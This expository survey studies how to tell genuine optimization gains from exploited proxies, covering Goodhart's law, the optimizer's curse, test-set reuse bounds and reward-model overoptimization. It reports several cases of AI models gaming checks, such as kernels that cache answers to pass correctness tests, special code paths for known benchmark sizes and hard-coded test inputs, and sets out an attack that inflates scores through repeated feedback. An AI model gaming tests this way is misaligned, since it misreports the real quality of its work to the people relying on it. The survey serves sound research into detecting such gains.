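# Telling real improvements from exploited measures when an optimization shows large early gains

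## What a gain on a proxy can mean

Optimization means searching for whatever does best on some measure. An engineer tunes an engine for fuel consumption, a school drills its pupils for an exam, and an AI system rewrites a program a hundred times and keeps the fastest version. The measure is nearly always a proxy for something else. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of people who care about education but measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. People use proxies because what they want is slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. So when the measure improves, especially by a lot in the first few attempts, someone has to check whether the thing they wanted has improved too.

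### The basic terms

The *target* is what the people running the optimization want to improve. The *proxy* is the measurable score they optimize in its place. It may leave out part of the target, weight the parts wrongly, or measure something that is only correlated with the target. The *optimizer* is whatever searches for better scores, such as a person, an institution, a program or biological evolution.

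*Selection pressure* means repeatedly keeping whatever scores best on the proxy. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used about the simplest form of it. Large language models (AI systems that write text and code) tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. In each round, the model proposed one new version of a kernel. A *harness*, the code that runs, checks and scores candidates, timed the new version, and the loop kept whichever of the old and new versions scored higher. Each run lasted ten to fifteen rounds.

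A gain in such a loop can come from a *genuine mechanism*, a cause that also improves the target under the conditions in which people will use the result. One example is a better way of fetching data from memory. A gain can also come from *proxy exploitation*, which raises the proxy without improving the target. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. In those runs, the kernel could store its answer on the first call, return it on every later call, and still pass the correctness checks.

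The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. "Target" here means the proxy, the number people must hit.

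The word "law" in "Goodhart's law" is a bit strong. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are also ways to raise it that bypass the goal. Even then, the proxy may not fail. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that nobody can fake them, as biologists assume of certain animal signals.

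### Where false gains come from

A *blind spot* is something that matters for the target but that the proxy does not measure. In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, fearing plague, paid a bounty for dead rats, and then for rat tails alone because the corpses were piling up. Residents brought in tails by the thousand. In their retelling, John and colleagues add that live rats without tails began to turn up, and that some people bred rats for the money. The government cared about how many rats were still alive, which the count of tails did not measure.

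A *simulation artifact* is a gain that depends on an error or simplification in a simulator and disappears outside it. A trick that looks like an artifact may still work in the real world, and only a real-world trial can settle the matter. Players of racing games, for example, often take a corner by sliding the car along the outside wall at full throttle, which saves time when the game penalizes scraping only lightly. The move seems likely to wreck a real car, but Sports Illustrated's *NASCAR to penalize wall-riding move inspired by video games in the future* (2023) reports that the driver Ross Chastain, who had learned it from a console game, used it to gain five places at Martinsville in 2022. His circumstances were unusual. According to NASCAR's *Ross Chastain wants to make a different kind of history at Martinsville* (2024), he needed at least two places to reach the championship race,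 and it was the final lap, so the car did not have to survive another corner. NASCAR has since made the move punishable on safety grounds.

*Unrealistic conditions* can also spoil a test that involves no simulator. European carmakers must cut the carbon dioxide emissions of the cars they sell, and the official figures come from a standard laboratory test. Since 2021, as the European Environment Agency explains, new cars also carry a device that records how much fuel they burn on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared official and on-road emissions in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, official emissions of new cars fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%. The gap was by far the largest for plug-in hybrids, which in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test procedure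 overestimates how much of the time owners drive on electricity. Most of the official reduction did not occur on the road because the gap between the two figures grew. If every car had consistently burned a fifth more on the road than in the laboratory, a 16% cut in laboratory emissions would still have meant a 16% cut on the road.

*Leakage* is information about the answers or the test that reaches the optimizer and would not be available in real use. A pupil who has seen the exam paper is a familiar example, but leakage in software can be less obvious. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) comes from a team whose AI agents wrote kernels for a competition with fixed test inputs. The agents proposed hard-coding properties of those inputs so that the kernel could skip some of its work, and the team at first accepted this to see how far the score would go. Then the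 organizers switched to fresh inputs. The team judges that six of its ten shortcuts would fail on these, and it now counts all ten as cheating.

*Lucky selection* requires only noise in the scores. If a hundred people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will probably get nine or ten right, but should still expect to get five of the next ten. Something similar happens even when the scoring isn't random, if the proxy and target are only loosely related. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone, which will get tall players but should expect some disappointment in how they play. How much disappointment to expect is a mathematical question, and the answer depends partly on how many candidates there were.

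### Why intent does not matter

The definition of proxy exploitation does not require a cheater, although words like "gaming" and "hacking" suggest one. John and colleagues argue that even if the candidates are passive and the variation among them is random, selection will eventually arrive at whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, regardless of its effect on the goal.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a model of this process in which no scientist ever cheats. Laboratories differ in their methods, and those that publish most are imitated most and send out the most students to found new laboratories. Careless methods produce more positive results, which are easier to publish. In the model, methods got worse and the share of false discoveries rose. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The model shows only that this can happen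 among honest scientists, but the paper also reports evidence consistent with it having happened. Across 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, average power for small effects in the social and behavioural sciences was 0.24, with no sign of a rise over six decades of calls for improvement.

Gallego's kernels include a case with no visible intent to exploit the test. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that the program uses three times per thread in the mode the harness tested and fifteen times in a mode it did not test. The rewrite made the tested mode 2.1 times as fast and cut the other to about a third of its original speed. In ten rounds of written reasoning, the model never mentioned the other mode. Elsewhere in the same study, the models seem more aware of what they are doing. GPT-5.5, for example, justified one special path by remarking that the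 benchmark sizes were already known. Intent makes no difference to somebody who wants to use the kernel on other sizes, but it does affect how far to trust the optimizer next time.

### What carries over to fresh cases

The *in-sample score* is the score on the cases the optimizer could use for feedback. A *held-out test* measures performance on cases that gave the optimizer no feedback, and *transfer* is how much of an in-sample gain remains on that test.

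Suppose a program scores 100 on both a set of tuning cases and a set of fresh cases. After a week of automated tuning, it scores 180 on the tuning cases and 110 on the fresh ones. It gained 80 points on the tuning cases, and 10 of those, or one eighth, carried over. This calculation depends on the old program's score on the fresh cases. If that had been 90, 20 points would have carried over. The fresh cases also have to stay out of the tuning. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of a common test for AI-written kernels, points out that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust to those tests without fixing the underlying bug.

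The obvious suspicion is that the other 70 points came from exploitation, and some may be luck. But the fresh cases may also have left no room for improvement. If no program can score above 110 on them, the tuned program did as well as possible. This is *benign non-transfer*, a real improvement that does not show on a held-out test. One of Gallego's kernels, which calculates waves in three dimensions, gained 26% on the tuning sizes and nothing on the held-out size, where both the old and new versions ran at 97% of what the hardware could do.

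Alternatively, the mechanism behind the gain may be real but narrow. For example, the invented program may have become very good at long documents, while the fresh cases are mostly short.

A count of failed transfers does not distinguish between these cases. Gallego examined each of the sixteen gains that failed to transfer and judged two of them benign. The count also missed four kernels that passed the held-out test because the written task description revealed what the test would contain and the models had prepared a special code path for it.

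### Genuine under which conditions

A narrow mechanism can be genuine for one user and worthless to another, because the definition of a genuine mechanism refers to the conditions of use. Two models in Gallego's study sped up a cryptographic routine that puts numbers into buckets. Their versions ran 8.4 and 6.9 times as fast as the original, using methods that suit numbers spread evenly over the buckets. On numbers that crowd into a few buckets, they ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast. Gallego classifies this as overfitting, which seems right for a general-purpose routine, but someone whose numbers do spread evenly would be right to call it an excellent speedup.

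The same thing happens when researchers try out an idea on a small AI model because they cannot afford to test it on a large one. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put the difficulty into notation. Write $\psi$ for a training recipe, meaning everything the developers control when they train a model (the architecture, the data, even the random seeds). Write $a$ for a change to the recipe and $y$ for the outcome. The effect of the change is

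$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, *for that recipe*. A clean experiment on a small model measures the effect for the small model's recipe, $\psi'$. Whether the effect is the same for $\psi$ is a further claim, and no number of additional small experiments can establish it. The record is mixed. König and colleagues cite a group that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several groups whose rules for predicting performance from model size and amount of data held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Nobody in the second set of cases exploited anything. The effects were real where the researchers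 found them.

Conditions of use also include the rest of the system that the improved part runs in. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites tests in which AI-written kernels with speedups of several times made the whole job at most 1.25 times as fast when run inside the production software they were meant for. Arithmetic alone can account for such a drop. If a kernel takes up a quarter of the running time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.23 times as fast.

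### Two questions for the evidence

Anyone who sees a large early gain would want to know how often such gains are false and which checks can distinguish false gains from real ones.

The size of a gain is a poor guide to whether it is real. The thousandfold speedups from stored answers were false, but honest work also produces large early gains when the starting point is crude and easy improvements remain. On one cryptographic task in Gallego's study, models found speedups of 4.8 to 27 times that persisted on a held-out test with a different number system. Another model's version ran 36.5 times as fast in-sample but gave wrong answers on the held-out test.

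It is not obvious that false gains should come early. Theory can explain why selection favours errors, but much of it concerns the long run. Neth gives conditions under which maximizing a proxy must eventually make things worse, but concedes that the result does not establish how soon. A proxy may also be what Neth calls "locally valid", meaning that near the starting point, raising the proxy also raises the target. If that is usually the case, early gains would be more trustworthy than later ones.

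Experiments can establish what causes what, which theory cannot, because researchers who choose the reward themselves or plant a shortcut know the right answer. However, the rate of exploitation they find depends on how attractive they made the shortcut. Records of automated AI researchers at work show when false gains appear during a run. Case reports from simulators and speed tests are good evidence of what can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because people write up the startling cases. Re-tests of whole batches of published results are better for estimating frequency because they also count the gains that held. Drug discovery, trading and schools can add years of follow-up, which AI research mostly lacks and which is long enough to see whether a drug helped patients or a trading strategy made money.

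## Theory: why selecting on a measured score favours errors

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an optimizer tries 100 versions of a program and keeps the one with the best score. Each score is the version's true improvement plus a measurement error that averages zero, so each score is unbiased on its own. The winner's score will still be too high on average, because an error that raises a version's score also makes that version more likely to win. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

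If three options are all truly worth zero and their measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring option will measure 0.85 on average, all of it error. This expected disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to score highest. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction, which fixed a faulty simulation, gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At that spacing, the best option scores highest 73% of the time.

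For a larger search, write $V$ for a candidate's true value, $X$ for the error and $M = V + X$ for the score. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$. To find out what the winner is really worth, use

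$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, M,$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. Here the fraction is one half. The winner measures 3.55 and is truly worth about 1.77.

Picking the top-scoring candidate was still the right decision. A candidate picked at random is worth zero on average, and even somebody who could see the true values would only get 2.51. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the choice is fine and only the estimate of its value is too optimistic. The natural remedy is therefore to shrink the estimate, in this example by half, but it is difficult to know how much to shrink it. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread of the true values from all the candidates together.

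The same formula gives the following averages for other searches. "Quiet" means an error with standard deviation 1, and "noisy" means 3.

| Candidates tried | Quiet test: best score | Quiet test: true value | Noisy test: best score | Noisy test: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

The noisy test's best scores are more than twice as high, but the candidates it selects have less than half the true value. In both cases, the winner's true value still rises as the search gets longer. With normal, independent errors, a longer search may waste effort but doesn't make the winner worse.

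### Rare large faults

Unlike normal errors, bugs affect only a few candidates, but they can raise those candidates' scores absurdly high. The kernels that stored their answers, for example, seemed to run a thousand times faster.

Suppose 1% of candidates contain a bug that raises the score more than any real improvement could. The highest-scoring candidate will then contain a bug whenever at least one candidate does. The chance that 100 independent candidates include none is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the winner contains a bug with probability 63%. With 10 candidates the probability is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

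More searching can now lower the winner's true value, even though the best score only goes up. In the quiet test from the table, if a candidate with the bug is worth zero, the winner's average true value is about 1.0 after 10 candidates and peaks at about 1.1 after 20 to 25. It then falls to 0.65 after 100 and almost to zero after 1,000.

The assumption of independent candidates probably underestimates how strongly selection favours errors in a loop that builds each version on the current best one. Once a bug like this gets in, no version without it can outscore the one that has it, so the loop will never remove it.

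### Heavy tails

Mathematicians study this difference through the tails of distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. An error $X$ has a *heavy tail* if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ goes to infinity with $x$ for every $t > 0$, which means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal errors have light tails. If two normal quantities add up to something huge, both are probably large, but when two quantities have heavy tails, one probably accounts for nearly all of a huge sum. For example, two insurance claims totalling ten million probably consist of one very large claim and one small one.

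Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this means for selection. Take only candidates whose score $V + X$ exceeds a threshold, and keep raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, and the true value has no ceiling, the expected true value of the chosen candidates grows without limit. If instead the independent error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then under mild technical conditions

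$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The chosen candidates end up no better than candidates picked at random, which is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title.

The paper mainly concerns the training of language models. Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They also subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail to help when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model could very rarely give a wildly overrated answer and so raise its average reward by any amount while barely changing its behaviour.

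Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models and found rewards that mostly looked light-tailed. Even when they searched deliberately for high-scoring text, using it would have earned a tiny reward and incurred a large penalty. The light tails are reassuring, but the good result also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. In their example of what can go wrong, true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The test is exact for candidates whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and has noise with standard deviation 2 for those in between. It has no bias for any candidate and no heavy tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to middling candidates with big errors, so selecting on ever higher scores can't push the average true value past 1.

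These results describe the limit, but not how much selection is too much. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for errors with thick, power-law tails. If the proxy and the goal have correlation $\rho$, it may be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1%, as a loop does when it picks the best of 100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

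Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent and found that selecting on the proxy can either raise or lower the goal. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between them approaches zero among the top scorers. In this case, which they call benign, the top scorers are good as a group, but their ranking within the group reveals very little about the goal. In a second example, large errors occur mostly in candidates that are poor on the goal, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. There, a lighter tail made the decline *faster*. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires some knowledge of how errors relate to quality, as well as the thickness of the tail.

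### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse and the rare bug break the link between proxy and target in different ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that link can break.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. These views are compatible because someone who knows the size of the noise can predict how inflated the best score will be, even though they can't prevent the inflation.

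In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization reaches a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted a straight line to data that curve further out, or because the measurement itself becomes inaccurate, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Many simulation artifacts belong here, and so, roughly, does the rare bug. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate, since the change is sharp and ordinary candidates show no sign of it.

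*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks the proxy's link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn no more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a system that maximizes its score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

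*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The people of Hanoi who bred rats for the bounty are an example, and Manheim and Garrabrant use a similar story about cobras in colonial India. It makes little sense to assume a fixed distribution of errors in such cases, because people look for the errors that benefit them.

Timing a kernel 100 times and averaging cuts random timing error to a tenth, so it works well against the regressional kind of error. Averaging doesn't help when a kernel returns stored answers, because the kernel will get the same fast time on all 100 runs.

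### What reusing a test costs

The errors discussed so far are fixed features of the candidates. An optimizer that receives feedback can also adapt its candidates to the particular cases in the test. Alongside the kernel experiment, Gallego derived a limit on this adaptation.

Imagine a harness with $N$ test cases, each an independent draw from the whole range of cases that matter. On each case a candidate scores somewhere between a lowest and a highest possible value, and $B$ is the distance between those two. The measured score is the average over the $N$ cases, and the true score is the average over the whole range. The optimizer submits candidates one after another and receives feedback on each. Let $k$ be the total amount of feedback in bits, where a yes-or-no answer is one bit, and let $\beta$ be the risk of error that the user will tolerate. Define

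$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Then with probability at least $1 - \beta$, no candidate that the optimizer submits has a measured score more than $r$ above its true score.

The proof uses the fact that an optimizer can react only to the feedback it has received. If its random choices are fixed in advance, everything it might submit forms a tree: a first candidate, then one candidate for each possible answer to the first, and so on. With $k$ bits of feedback, the tree holds at most $2^{k+1}$ candidates, including the starting one. The whole tree is fixed before anyone draws the test cases, so each candidate counts as chosen without seeing the test. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a given candidate scores more than $r$ too high is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. The chance that this happens anywhere in the tree is therefore at most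 $2^{k+1}e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

Gallego applies it to a run of ten rounds on three test configurations, where the only feedback is whether the new version beat the old one. That gives $k = 10$ and $N = 3$. With $\beta = 0.05$,

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 3.00}{6}} \approx 1.33\,B.$$

The margin is wider than the entire scale, so the score provides no guarantee. The models in the experiment received detailed timings rather than single bits, which widens the margin to 14.9 times the scale. To reduce the margin for a ten-round run to a tenth of the scale, the harness would need about 530 test cases with one-bit feedback, or about 67,000 with detailed timings.

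Three cases are so few that the margin is wide even without reuse. For a single candidate picked in advance and tested once, the same inequality gives a margin of 0.71 $B$. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 0.04 $B$ for a single candidate and rises only to 0.07 $B$ after ten yes-or-no answers. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so a score may be accurate even when its margin is too wide to be useful.

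A cleverer proof could not shrink the margin much in general, because Gallego also constructed an attack that inflates the score at a matching rate. The attack needs programs that can tell which of $m$ equally common groups a test case belongs to, and that can perform better or worse than a base level by an amount $\sigma$ on whichever groups the optimizer chooses. The optimizer arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on the first group and badly on the second, and checks whether this program beats a plain one. The result shows which of the two groups has, by chance, more cases in the test. After $m/2$ of these comparisons, the optimizer builds a program that does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the other.

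That program is no better than the plain one, since outside the test the groups are equally common and the gains and losses cancel. But its measured score is too high by at least $\tfrac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{m/N}$ on average, if there are at least four test cases per group. With 48 cases, 12 groups and $\sigma$ as large as possible, six yes-or-no questions are guaranteed to inflate the score by about 3 points out of 100 on average. In Gallego's simulation, they inflated it by 14. The inflation and the certified margin both grow like $\sqrt{k/N}$.

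A kernel can easily recognize test cases, because it has to read the size of its input anyway and can branch on it. Recognition gets harder if the cases come from a huge range in which no single case is likely. Gallego proved that a program that can recognize only a few individual cases then gains almost nothing. But a program may instead treat "all large inputs" as one group. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely cases, grouping by range inflated the score more than forty times as much as recognizing individual cases did. Researchers have also designed ways to limit the feedback from a test set so that it can be reused more times.

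### Do false gains come early?

None of these results fixes the point in a run at which false gains appear. There are two rival predictions.

One argument is that exploits come first because they are easy to find. Storing an answer takes a few lines of code, while finding a better way to move data through memory takes skill. If, to use invented numbers, each attempt has a 1% chance of finding an exploit and a 0.1% chance of finding an equally large genuine breakthrough, the exploit comes first in about ten runs out of eleven. But it may not come early, since about half of all runs would get through 68 attempts without finding an exploit. Exploits dominate the first few rounds only if they are common or the optimizer tries the easy tricks first. When the starting point is crude, many genuine improvements are also easy to find.

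The other prediction is that the proxy and target rise together at first and diverge later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper describes the program's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces in that space. The proxy and target are two directions with some angle between them.

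In an invented two-dimensional example, $x$ and $y$ can't be negative and can't add up to more than 8. The target is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$. Both equal 3 at the starting point, $x = y = 1$. The steepest way up the proxy leads to $x = 5$, $y = 3$, where the proxy is 13 and the target is 11. The total has then reached its limit, so the proxy can rise further only by trading $y$ for $x$. This ends at $x = 8$, $y = 0$, where the proxy is 16 and the target has fallen to 8.

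In general, if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees and the search starts away from the faces, the first stretch always improves the target. The path turns each time it hits a new face, and may then head away from the target. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy climbs less and less steeply along such a path. In the example, it gains 2.2 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.7 on the second. So here the large early gain is real and the small late gain is false, the reverse of the first prediction.

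To see how often the decline happens, they trained on many pairs of reward functions in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. The target ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments and at its highest point in the rest. Because they drew the rewards at random, this figure is a poor estimate of how often the decline happens in real projects, but it suggests that the decline is common but not inevitable.

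The paper uses this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline. Such a rule needs a bound $\theta$ on the angle between the target's direction and the proxy's. A step is then safe for every possible target only if it points within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy. In the example $\theta$ is about 37 degrees, so steps within 53 degrees of the proxy are safe. The second stretch lies at 72 degrees, so a cautious optimizer would stop before it. Someone with no idea how far off the proxy might be can't apply the rule, and someone who sets $\theta$ too high will stop while real gains remain.

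The two predictions apply to different kinds of search, so they conflict less than they seem to. The geometric path moves in small steps from its starting point. A language model that rewrites a program can jump to a distant design, so it may reach an exploit in one step at any time. Three of the kernel runs that Gallego traced look like a mixture of the two, with both scores rising together until a shortcut appeared.

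### An objection to the standard proxy model

A well-known 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supports a broader claim, that maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually does harm. Neth restates and then criticizes the model.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of features. More of each is better, but resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the features. When the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes. To show that this leads to actual harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it means that the state can't keep moving in any direction forever without either exhausting the resources or pushing the true value below any given level.

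Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose that people care equally about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, so that the true value is $x + y$. Neither can go below zero, and resources allow any combination with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if people start at $x = y = 3$, but a rise from 4 if they start at $x = y = 2$. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. It guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall low enough. The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

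Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, fully maximizing the proxy must leave things worse than they are today. The condition seems easy to meet for kernels. If the proxy is speed and the neglected feature is correctness on untested inputs, a kernel that is always wrong on those inputs is worse than the slow original, however fast it runs.

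A defender of the original model has a good reply to the second objection. Neth's example of a true value with a lower limit uses an S-shaped curve to squash $x + y$ into the range from 0 to 1. Squashing doesn't change which states are better than which, so one can apply the original theorem to plain $x + y$, find that the proxy leads to a state far down the ranking, and conclude that this state ranks equally low under the squashed value. This reply doesn't work in every case, but it works for Neth's example. The first objection still holds, because how low the true value can go depends on the situation, and no theorem can determine it.

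Neither version helps much with early gains, because both describe where optimization ends if it goes on long enough. Under Actual Balance, the true value might fall at the first step or only after a long improvement. A run of ten rounds may stop well before these results apply. Neth suggests stopping when things start getting worse, which assumes that someone can detect the decline.

### Judging a single gain

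Suppose a run has just produced a tenfold gain. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fault is behind it, once someone supplies three numbers. The following are invented for illustration. Faults occur in 5% of runs. A tenfold gain appears in 20% of faulty runs and in 0.1% of sound ones. Then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{tenfold gain}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

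In 100,000 runs, faulty runs would produce 1,000 tenfold gains and sound runs would produce 95. A tenfold gain therefore raises the probability that a run is faulty from 5% to 91%, because such gains are 200 times as common among faulty runs as among sound ones. A gain of a size equally common in both groups would leave the probability at 5%.

The suspicion is also hard to dispel. If the program then passes a check that catches nine faults in ten and never raises a false alarm, 100 faulty runs remain alongside the 95 sound ones, so it is still slightly more likely than not that the gain comes from a fault.

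But changing one of the inputs can make a fault unlikely. If the starting program was so crude that 5% of sound runs achieve a tenfold gain, the probability of a fault before any checks drops from 91% to 17%. Theory alone can't show which of these situations a given run is in. A better formula for interpreting the score can't either, because a worthless program like the one in Gallego's attack can get exactly the same score as a program that really improved. Someone has to count how often faulty and sound runs produce such gains, or examine the winning program to find out why it is fast.

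## Experiments on training with imperfect or meaningless rewards

When a real project reports a tenfold gain, someone has to work out afterwards whether a fault caused it. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by running controlled experiments. They choose a reward, train a model on it, and track a second, trusted score that stands in for the target and is not used in training. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the researchers can see that the gain is false and when it became so.

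Some of these experiments use a reward that approximates the trusted score fairly well but imperfectly. Others use a reward that is meaningless by design, such as a coin toss, and some models have still improved a great deal.

### A trusted score beside the proxy

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

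They optimized a language model's answers against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the model itself. To measure how far either method had gone, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized behaviour and the original. The best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 to about 3.2. The gold score, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

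$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. The formulas are fitted to data and have no derivation. But Gao and colleagues chose the first formula when they had seen results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

The best-of-$n$ curve for the gold score is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halfway to the peak, the gold score has reached three quarters of its maximum gain. The proxy score rises faster than the gold score from the start, so it overstates early gains, but most of the real improvement also comes early. This agrees with the geometric prediction that proxy and target rise together before they diverge.

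For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula for the gold score has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues think it probably fails there, so it can't be relied on for the first few steps of training. They observed that reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-$n$ does, and later reaches a higher gold peak.

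These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are messier. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons remained more reliable under optimization. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the optimized model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had little effect on when the gold score peaked. However, Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that the curves might not apply to models that can.

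Later work has extended and qualified the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the trusted score, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty automatic checkers, gives the starting model a larger role than Gao and colleagues found for its size, because a model can exploit a fault only if it sometimes produces whatever triggers the fault. It cites an experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers primed it to, while similarly sized models from Alibaba's Qwen family did not.

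### Easy features and early gains

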